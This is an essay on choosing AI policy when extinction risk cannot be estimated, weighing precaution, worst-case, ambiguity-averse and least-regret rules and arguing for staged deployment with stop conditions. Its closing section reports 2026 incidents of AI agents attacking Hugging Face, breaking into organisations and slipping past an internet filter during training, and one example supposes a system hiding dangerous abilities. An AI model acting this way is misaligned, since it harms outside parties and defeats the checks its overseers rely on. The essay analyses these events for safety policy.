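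- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened.
- **A model.** Astronomers can work out how often huge asteroids strike from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.
- **Judgment.** A forecaster with a good record can ask for trust without giving reasons, but a good record on elections tells us little about AI.

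Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a chance close to zero. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

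The difference between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates can change the decision. Suppose that, relative to stopping, safe development is worth 10 and extinction is worth −1,000. The break-even probability of extinction is then 10/1,010, or about 1%. The superforecasters' median is below that, so going ahead is better if they are right, while the experts' median is above it, so stopping is better if they are.

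Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we couldn't catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers, but exaggeration is easier to detect than they claim. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a figure below 1%. On a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. However, the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none of them happens, we have good reason to think the figure was too high, because if it were right, the chance of no disasters would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. We still couldn't tell whether someone who is good at forecasting floods is also good at forecasting AI.

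Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop a company from publishing a model owes the company a better reason than some experts' hunches. That puts the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look closely at why risk estimates might be too high, for instance because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting, but not at why they might be too low.

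This is a good argument against restricting people because of a number nobody can explain. But the people an AI might harm can also reasonably object, as Olle Häggström did, that nobody asked for their consent.

### What a refusal to estimate commits people to

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They wanted policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and he asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. That seems a fair addition, and it fits their later wish, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, for policies that do no harm if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

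*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy, partly because they let others check who forecasts AI progress well. A vague warning such as "AI could be catastrophic" doesn't allow that, because it is compatible with both a 1% and a 60% chance of catastrophe, and no outcome could prove it wrong.

A more basic reply is that a government must either let companies go ahead or stop them while it waits for better evidence, even if it declines to name a probability. Either choice is sensible only for some range of probabilities. With the values above, a government that lets companies go ahead acts as if the chance of extinction were below 1%, and one that stops them acts as if it were higher.

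In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) accepts that we can infer probabilities from people's choices, but he doubts that they are worth much. We could also infer probabilities from the choices his Labradors make about cars and strangers. People can act as if the chance of an event were below 1% without having any reason to believe that it is.

He is right that an implied probability isn't evidence, but it is still useful for checking a decision. We can ask someone who wants to go ahead whether they really think the chance is below 1%, and someone who wants to stop whether they really think it is above 1%. If both say they have no idea, they need one of the several rules that work without a single probability.

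### The precautionary principle

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states the weak form of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. People act on the same principle when they buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire.

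In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the weak form of the principle a truism, but a useful one. He cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem, a position the weak form rules out. Its main fault is that it rules out very little else. It doesn't tell a government which measures to take, and it applies only to cost-effective ones, which are hard to identify when nobody knows how likely the damage is.

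The strong form goes much further. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

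The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker of a new product comes from history. People who suspected that asbestos caused disease had to prove it, and by the time they could, many workers had already breathed it in. The maker also usually knows more about the product than the public does and can better afford to test it.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids everything. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it is safe, some patients avoid side effects and others die of the disease. Both allowing the drug and banning it threaten health, so the principle forbids both, along with any compromise between them. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice losses more than missed gains, and assume that nature is harmless and only human inventions are dangerous. As a result, they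 apply the principle only to the danger they are looking at. Europe, for example, has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

The Wingspread statement does include a partial answer, since it requires people to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action". Its supporters can therefore say they never meant to ignore the dangers of doing without a technology. But if a developer only has to show that a technology is safer than the alternatives, we have to compare risks again, and the principle no longer gives us a way to do that when we can't estimate them.

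Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and even stronger evidence might justify limiting what they do. This is sensible for most products, but it works less well if the first strong evidence of harm would be the disaster itself.

The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more technical difficulty. Under a rule that always selects the option with the lower chance of disaster, however small the difference, no gain can be big enough to justify a tiny increase in that chance. Yet people accept such an increase whenever they drive to a party. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to cases where nobody can give probabilities, which are the cases the principle's supporters usually have in mind.

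Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, base the precautionary principle on what modern societies wish to avoid, not on a moral truth. That may explain why governments adopt it, but a society still has to decide what to do when avoiding one danger exposes it to another.

### Judging by the worst case

The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is more exact. A decision-maker following it chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities.

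Gardiner (2006) illustrates the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, with a choice between two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, you should surely take the second.

But the rule gives bad advice in other cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. The worst-case rule picks the 7 or 6, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore uses the rule only when four conditions hold. He took most of them from the political philosopher John Rawls:

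1. People can't estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very unreliably.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options it rejects could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner thought climate change met these conditions because nobody could predict its costs reliably, the costs might be catastrophic, and rich economies could afford to cut emissions.

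The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. A healthy person who is content with life may care little about what AI could add, but Bostrom's patients who will die without new treatments care a great deal. Sunstein makes the same objection about money, health and safety. He adds that if people do care little about the gains, the rule is trivial, because they should obviously give up something they barely value to avoid a possible catastrophe.

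Gardiner's conditions also require that holding back have an acceptable worst case. If a pandemic that AI could have stopped might kill billions, the rule no longer favours holding back. The conditions therefore support caution mainly for people who think the world without advanced AI is fairly safe.

The fourth condition excludes unrealistic threats, because anybody can invent a catastrophe. Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar conditions, including what Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". But calling a threat unrealistic means calling it very improbable, so even this rule needs a rough judgment about probability. People who disagree about whether AI could take over the world will disagree about whether the rule applies to that threat.

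Economists have long objected that only someone infinitely afraid of risk would use the worst-case rule, since it could mean turning down great wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein answers that the example assumes a known probability, whereas the rule is for people who don't have one. He also thinks such people are rare. Regulators can often say, for example, that a risk is above 1% and below 5%, even if they can't be more precise.

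*There is no core to precaution* expresses doubt that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and instead describes various precautionary practices in navigation. This doubt may be justified. A ship's captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and sounds the horn, and none of these actions follows from comparing the worst case of sailing with the worst case of staying in port.

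### Ambiguity aversion

People who know only a range of probabilities can use a less extreme rule. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one, yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think red is more likely. The other two bets both include yellow, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" should think black is more likely. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

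Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) set out conditions under which a person chooses like this consistently. The person has a set *C* of probabilities that could be right, and values an option at the lowest expected value that any of them gives:

value of an option = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of its expected value under *p*.

The number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. A bet on black could therefore have no chance of winning, while a bet on red has a chance of exactly 1/3. A bet on "red or yellow" could have a chance as low as 1/3, while "black or yellow" has exactly 2/3. The rule compares the lowest possible chances, so it picks red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do.

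In the first example, going ahead brought either a gain of 10 or a loss of 50. If the chance of the loss is between 1% and 10%, the lowest expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an ambiguity-averse person goes ahead. If the chance is between 5% and 50%, a range for which ordinary expected value couldn't settle the choice, the lowest is −20, so they hold back.

The rule uses far more information than the worst-case rule, which would have held back both times. The rule's main fault is that only the most pessimistic probability in the set counts. If one expert in a hundred puts the chance at 50%, the whole decision may depend on whether 50% belongs in the set, and the rule gives no way to decide that. People who use it also have to be as pessimistic about holding back as about going ahead, or they will get the answer they started with.

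Some people prefer a weighted average of the most pessimistic and most optimistic expected values. For a chance between 5% and 50%, those are −20 and 7. If we give the pessimistic value a weight of *a*, going ahead is worth −20*a* + 7(1 − *a*), which is positive when *a* is below about 26%. But nobody has a good argument for any particular *a*.

Pessimism of this kind differs from ordinary dislike of risk. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to concentrate on bad outcomes. The first is that we can't give exact probabilities and should assume unfavourable ones. The second is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know the odds. Someone who relies only on the first should become less cautious as the evidence improves, unless the evidence is bad news, while someone who relies on the second may stay cautious.

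### Ruin

In 2014, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, and four co-authors defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle. They would apply it only to ruin that could spread through a whole system, such as a plague, and not to contained harm such as a car crash.

Their main point concerns repeated risks. If an activity carries a chance *r* of ruin each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *r* is. At a risk of one in a thousand a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. So we shouldn't judge such a risk by one year's harms and benefits.

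This is the best argument for treating extinction differently from other harms. It also explains why Taleb and his co-authors applied the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to small-scale nuclear power, which they thought could do only local damage.

The argument that repeating a risk makes ruin certain assumes that the yearly risk doesn't fall. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never reaches 2%. Amodei hopes that pacing AI will reduce its risk in something like this way, but whether the risk would fall that fast is disputed.

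Refusing a technology may also carry some chance of ruin, for example from engineered germs. If using it and refusing it both carry such a chance, we can't forbid both. We would have to compare the two chances, but nobody can defend an estimate of either.

Another problem is deciding what counts as a possible ruin. Gardiner also thought genetically modified crops were a good case for precaution, but Sunstein says that this example, like that of nuclear power, now looks "badly out of date". Taleb and his co-authors could answer that years without visible harm don't prove there is no hidden danger. That is true, but they could say the same of almost anything that spreads.

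### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a similar conclusion about climate change from ordinary economics. His "dismal theorem" says that, on certain assumptions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to make sure of a little extra consumption in the future. The assumptions are:

- We have too little data to know how likely extreme damage is, so worse and worse outcomes become less probable only slowly. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
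- An extra unit of consumption becomes more and more valuable as people get poorer, without limit.
- Nothing puts a floor under how poor people could become.

Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption divided by today's. With the usual formula for utility, the value of an extra unit of future consumption is proportional to e^(−γ*y*), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the average value is proportional to e^(−γ*m* + γ²*s*²/2), which is finite. But if we have to estimate *s* from a few observations, our uncertainty about *s* means that *y* follows a Student's *t* distribution instead. The probability of a very low *y* then shrinks only like a power of *y*, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, so the average is infinite.

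A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.25% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much as today at a tenth, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth and a million times as much at a thousandth. These cases add 1, then 50, then 2,500 to the average, and the sum grows without limit.

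The theorem is a useful warning that the extreme cases in a calculation like this can outweigh all the others combined, so an analyst who leaves them out because they are improbable may get the wrong answer.

But its conclusion depends on consumption having no floor. The example gives 51 if consumption can't fall below a hundredth of today's level, and 2,551 if the floor is a thousandth. Weitzman accepted that a real analysis needs some limit and was troubled that so much depended on where to put it. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and people's preferences. Robert Pindyck argued that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a limit, a fat tail doesn't always justify paying more than a thin one.

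The theorem also can't guide a society that faces several dangers of this kind. If we should pay without limit to avoid a climate catastrophe, we should presumably do the same for AI, pandemics and asteroids, but we can't spend the same money on all of them. In a related objection, AI as Normal Technology compares the reasoning of people who give extinction an almost infinite negative value to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is worth any sacrifice. An infinite stake makes the probability irrelevant, so it would justify drastic action against any danger we can't completely rule out.

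### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. He started from the value of people's freedom to innovate, and argued that anyone who wants to restrict it should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

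More's best point is that a ban also has victims, who are hard to see because nobody knows whom the missing technology would have saved. He also stressed that people learn by experimenting. A rule requiring proof of safety in advance would probably have stopped much of the medicine and machinery we now depend on, because people proved it safe by using it.

More's principle has two faults when the danger is large and unfamiliar. It makes restrictions proportional to the probability of harm, which doesn't help if we can't estimate that probability. It also relies on learning about a technology by adopting it, which can't protect people from ruin. More didn't oppose all restrictions, so he could accept strict rules for a technology that might kill everyone. But he would want evidence of the danger first, and his opponents fear that the evidence would come too late.

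The strong precautionary principle and the proactionary principle mostly disagree about who has the burden of proof. This wouldn't matter if there were enough evidence, but when there is hardly any, whoever has the burden loses. Assigning the burden therefore almost decides the question, and neither principle gives a neutral way to assign it.

### Least regret and equal weights

The least-regret rule is meant to count missed benefits without using probabilities. For each possible state of the world, the decision-maker calculates each option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option in that state. The decision-maker then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

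The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, or the lake might recover or die regardless. The lake's death is worth −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water is worth −5.

| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
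|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

The encyclopedia's table has 5 in place of the first −5, but the regrets it lists are correct only for −5. Under the worst-case rule, we should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under the least-regret rule, we should add the chemical, because the largest possible regret is then 5 rather than 7. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the truly precautionary choice, while other writers prefer the least-regret rule because it takes into account the lake we might have saved.

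A fault of the rule is that adding an option that is sure to be rejected can change the choice between the others. Suppose somebody proposes an expensive rescue plan worth −8 if the lake would otherwise die and −30 in the other two cases. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is 30. But it raises the best possible result in the last column to −8, so the largest regret from adding the chemical rises to 9, while that from doing nothing stays at 7. Under the rule, doing nothing is now the better choice.

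A simpler rule is to give each outcome the same probability and take the average. But the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes, as it did with the different lists of ways to be fine or ruined.

### Three rules and one table

The three rules can be compared on a simplified choice about a new technology. The technology may succeed, it may do grave harm, or a separate disaster may strike that the technology would have averted. People can proceed at full speed, hold back, or proceed in stages, with the option to stop. All the figures are invented.

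| | Success | Grave harm from the technology | Disaster it would have averted | Worst result | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 50 | −1,000 | −283 | 1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −333 | 1,050 |
| Go in steps | 60 | −400 | −400 | −400 | −247 | 450 |

Going in steps is the best option under all three rules. It loses some of the benefit and protects only partly against each disaster, but it avoids the full loss of 1,000 in both cases.

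Suppose someone leaves out the disaster that the technology would have averted, perhaps because they assume life without it is safe. Holding back then gives 0 whatever happens, so its average is 0, against −170 for steps and −450 for proceeding. Its largest regret is only 100. Holding back is the best option under all three rules.

The final case includes that disaster again, but going in steps doesn't limit the technology's harm and so also loses the full 1,000. This might happen with a system that hides its dangerous abilities until nobody can stop it.

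| Version of the table | Worst-case rule | Equal weights | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | Steps | Steps | Steps |
| Without the averted disaster | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Steps don't limit the technology's harm | Tie between all three | Proceed | Tie between proceeding and steps |

Equal weighting now favors proceeding, because going in steps has the same worst result and smaller benefits. The worst-case rule doesn't favor any option, since each could lose 1,000.

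In this example, the choice of rule matters less than what goes in the table. In the first two versions the rules agree with one another, but removing one outcome reverses their advice. Two people who both judge by the worst case could therefore recommend opposite policies because only one of them thought about pandemics. They would gain more from arguing about which dangers belong in the table, and whether anyone could stop the harm partway, than from arguing about decision theory.

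The choice of rule matters in between. If steps limit the harm from the technology to 600 instead of 400, equal weights favour proceeding, while the worst-case and least-regret rules still favour steps. Equal weights favour proceeding once the harm under steps exceeds 510, but the worst-case rule favours steps until that harm reaches 1,000.

Rough odds would also be better than none. Someone who could defend a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of each disaster should proceed, because proceeding is worth 42.5 on average, compared with 14 for steps and −50 for holding back. If the chance of grave harm is 9% and the chance of the averted disaster is 1%, steps are still worth 14, but proceeding is worth only 0.5. If success and grave harm are about equally likely and the averted disaster is very unlikely, holding back is best.

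All three rules choose steps in the first table. That makes steps a reasonable choice, though not necessarily the best one, for people who can't give even rough odds, provided that going in steps would keep the loss near 400.

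## Proceeding in steps that can be stopped

The case for going in steps assumes that people who stop partway lose much less than people who don't. For that to be true, they must notice the danger early, keep it small until they do, and be able to stop. They also need some way to recover from the harms they miss.

### Preventing harm and recovering from it

Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of protecting people. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, while resilience means being able to recover from harms, including those that nobody predicted. A town that builds a sea wall is anticipating a flood. If it also trains rescue teams and keeps money in reserve, it can use them after a flood, a fire or an earthquake.

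Wildavsky had to defend resilience soon after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas in March 1979. The timing was awkward because he had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) argued, as Max More later would, that people learn by experimenting. The first models of any machine are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong.

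He also thought that guarding against every conceivable harm would create new dangers. Only large organisations could afford it, so small competitors would disappear and everyone would depend on the same few systems. If something unexpected went wrong, it would go wrong everywhere, and prevention would already have used up the resources needed to respond. He therefore wanted a country to keep several sources of energy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate.

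But he didn't want to rely on resilience alone, because too many disasters at once would overload anyone's ability to respond. He would guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, though he argues that learning from error is usually better.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Resilience requires less foresight but more resources that people can put to many uses, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation. They argue that richer societies are therefore safer, and point to the fall in American death rates. Typhoid, for example, killed about 27 people in every 100,000 a year at the start of the twentieth century and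 now kills almost nobody.

Typhoid is a strange example here, since cities got rid of it mostly through anticipation, by cleaning their water. They could do that because doctors had learned from earlier epidemics how the disease spread. This suggests that the strategies often work in sequence, with people surviving a harm and then using what they learned to prevent it.

### Four ways to govern a technology

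In *Resilience*, the lawyers Marchant and Stevens (2017) compare resilience with three older approaches. They sort the four by whether people act before or after a harm, and by whether the approach mainly lets a technology go ahead or mainly restrains it. The table includes their example of where each approach should come first.

| | Lets it go ahead | Restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | Risk analysis: estimate the risks and reduce them (a new chemical) | Precaution: hold back until somebody shows it is safe (altering a flu virus) |
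| **After harm** | Resilience: detect harm early and recover (artificial intelligence) | Liability: make whoever caused the harm pay (a self-driving car crash) |

Liability often fails when a technology is new. Suppose a worker breathes in carbon nanotubes, tiny fibres that many firms make, and they damage his lungs. He probably can't tell which firm made them or prove that they caused the damage. If the illness takes thirty years to appear, the firm may no longer exist.

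Resilience measures take effect after the harm, but people have to prepare them beforehand. Marchant and Stevens list examples such as monitoring products after sale, powers to recall them, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, stockpiles of emergency supplies, and off switches for machines.

They chose AI as their example for resilience because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant", a view that was easier to defend in 2017 than it is now. They write that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, which is why they put the altered flu virus under precaution. By that test, someone who now thinks AI could plausibly cause ruin should put AI under precaution too. ASU Law, where they both work, writes in its summary of the article that resilience shouldn't entirely replace approaches that act before harm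 occurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor built on this work in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to hire technical experts, fund research on risks, set up early warning systems, and protect both whistleblowers and institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press. They think these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about another group of measures, which includes encouraging competition and letting companies release models openly, so that anyone can download them. If AI's risks are ordinary, openness makes people safer because defenders get the same tools as attackers and outside researchers can study the models closely. But if a model might escape human control, openness makes it harder to stop. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now while getting ready to change course.

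Openly releasing a model is a permanent step in a programme that is supposed to rely on correction, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A company could reduce this problem by first offering the model only on its own computers, where it can still withdraw the model, and releasing it for download only after some months without serious harm.

A more basic limit of resilience is that it doesn't work against ruin. Going in steps helps against ruin only if some warning comes first and people act on it.

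### The procedure

Someone who wants to go ahead without knowing all the dangers can combine the two strategies as follows:

1. Name the harms that would stop the work.
2. Choose a sign that would appear before each harm.
3. Limit the scale until the sign has had a fair chance to appear.
4. Decide in advance who can stop the work.
5. Set the condition for resuming it.

Suppose a hospital wants to try an AI system that recommends doses of medicine. It most wants to avoid a patient dying of an overdose. A useful warning sign would be a recommendation of more than twice the right dose, which a pharmacist can catch before anyone gives the drug. So the hospital starts with one ward, where a pharmacist checks every recommendation. The chief pharmacist has the power to stop the trial, not the manager who promised savings from the system. If a dangerous recommendation appears, the engineers change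 the system, and the hospital resumes expanding the trial only after 1,000 checked recommendations in a row without another one. If the system still made such errors 0.3% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing that test.

The hospital should write all this down before it starts. Once staff have spent a year on the system, they will find it easy to explain away a bad result or decide that the harm wasn't the kind they had in mind.

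A useful warning sign can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a company expands the use of its system in ten steps, each with a 3% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If a warning sign appears before 80% of the disasters, and the company always stops in time when it sees one, the chance falls to about 6%. But if the sign also appears in 10% of the harmless steps, only about one alarm in five is real.

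People shouldn't ignore an alarm even after four false ones, because it raises the chance of disaster from 3% to about 20%. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, as in the first example of expected value, going ahead is worthwhile at 3% but not at 20%. People who have seen four false alarms will still be tempted to ignore the fifth.

Limiting the scale is also harder than it sounds. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though how many is disputed. The designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, and they relied on that assumption both to build the bomb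 and to decide how far away people would be safe. Anyone who tests a technology they don't fully understand should therefore prepare for a result several times worse than they expect.

### A trial or a tax

A company has some reason to run its own trials, but it bears only a small part of the harm its product might do. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm, so that the company takes all of it into account. In a May 2026 preprint, Guerreiro and colleagues show why this can fail when the company is more optimistic than the regulator.

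Their model has two periods, one developer and *N* identical households. Each household that uses the algorithm gets a benefit *u*, suffers an expected harm *i* itself, and imposes an expected harm *e* on every household. The regulator should allow release to everyone at once if

*u* − *i* ≥ (*N* + χ)*e*,

where χ is 1 if the developer suffers from the harm as much as a household does and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. Without regulation, the developer compares *u* − *i* only with χ*e*. In a country of ten million households, it counts at most about one ten-millionth of the harm to others.

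If the condition isn't met, the regulator should start with a trial. The chance that a trial on *m* households reveals the harm is (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number that would reveal it for certain and α, which is below 1, describes how quickly the chance rises with more testers. The best size for the trial, up to a maximum of κ, is

*m* = κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

where Λ is the expected value of what people could learn, divided by the expected loss from each tester.

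Suppose each user gains 10 and causes others a total harm of either 40 or nothing. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance of the harm, so it expects a net loss of 16 − 10 = 6 per user. The developer thinks the chance is only 10%. Under a tax on actual damage, it expects to pay 4 per user and keep 6, so it releases the algorithm to everyone at once.

The regulator could instead charge 16 per user in advance. The developer would then lose 6 on each tester, as society does, so it would run a trial first. But the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the trial will clear the algorithm, while the regulator thinks 60%, so the developer values the trial one and a half times as highly. If α is ½, it will recruit 1.5², or 2.25, times as many testers as the regulator would like, unless it reaches the maximum first. A higher tax could correct this, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic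 the developer was. If the regulator asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator to set the size of the trial directly, then either allow full release or make the developer withdraw the algorithm, depending on the result. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes. Financial regulators have used a similar approach since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on a limited number of customers. In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily took a similar approach with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

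The economists judge every outcome in their model by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator's excessive pessimism never counts as a mistake. In practice, an overly pessimistic regulator could keep a good product off the market for years. The economists acknowledge that taxes and liability work better when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two sides mostly agree. They also mention that large firms may influence the regulator.

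Two of the model's assumptions matter more for very capable AI. The first is that harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial can do only a little damage. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no ordinary users. The second is that the developer can withdraw the algorithm. If the developer can't, the regulator must decide whether to allow the release based on what it already believes.

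### Preparing before the evidence is complete

A regulator also has to decide when to act. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early evidence, they may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may have no protection when the harm arrives.

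Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, offer a way to reduce the dilemma. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and they want governments to avoid heavy regulation now but build up the ability to regulate well later. Their case relies on four assumptions:

- AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
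- A technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for it.

In the meantime, they would have AI companies report on their most advanced models, protect employees who reveal dangers, and strengthen the government bodies that test models. They would also help companies protect their models from theft, since a government can't control a model that a foreign rival has already copied. Much of this costs taxpayers money but barely slows innovation.

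They also suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a named event occurs. These are a legal version of choosing a sign in advance, and a Californian bill of 2024, SB 1047, shows how hard that choice is. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the world's best reasoning systems. Winter and Bullock conclude that legislators should let an agency update the definition of which models a law covers.

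They would spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. This resembles the reasoning that made Weitzman's theorem hard to use, since enormous stakes can justify almost any expense. It is more reasonable here because hiring experts and collecting reports can't do much harm if the danger turns out small. But it doesn't tell a government which preparations to pay for first.

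A harder problem is that a government which waits until regulation is clearly necessary may not pass it in time. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against cancelling state laws before there is a federal one, but it also supports this concern. If-then rules avoid the delay only if legislators pass them beforehand.

They also do not ask for wider emergency powers, because they fear that a government would abuse them. They cite a dispute in which the American defence department appears to have punished Anthropic over a contract by using powers meant for use against foreign adversaries. Their caution is understandable, but it may leave officials without the power to stop the work quickly, even if they see the warning in time.

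### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, which shows how parts of the procedure work in practice.

After OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These measures came after the harm, but a separate decision in August was closer to the procedure. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stronger security controls. OpenAI did this because of an ability the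 model might have, not because the model had attacked anyone, and the work could continue once it met the controls.

Anthropic's partial pause also followed harm. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The length of the pause matters less in judging it than what had to change before the work resumed.

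The trigger for OpenAI's next pause is less clear. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. On this account, it reacted to a nearly harmless sign of a problem that could have been much worse. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, so the warning may already have been months old. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it kept that judgment within the company.

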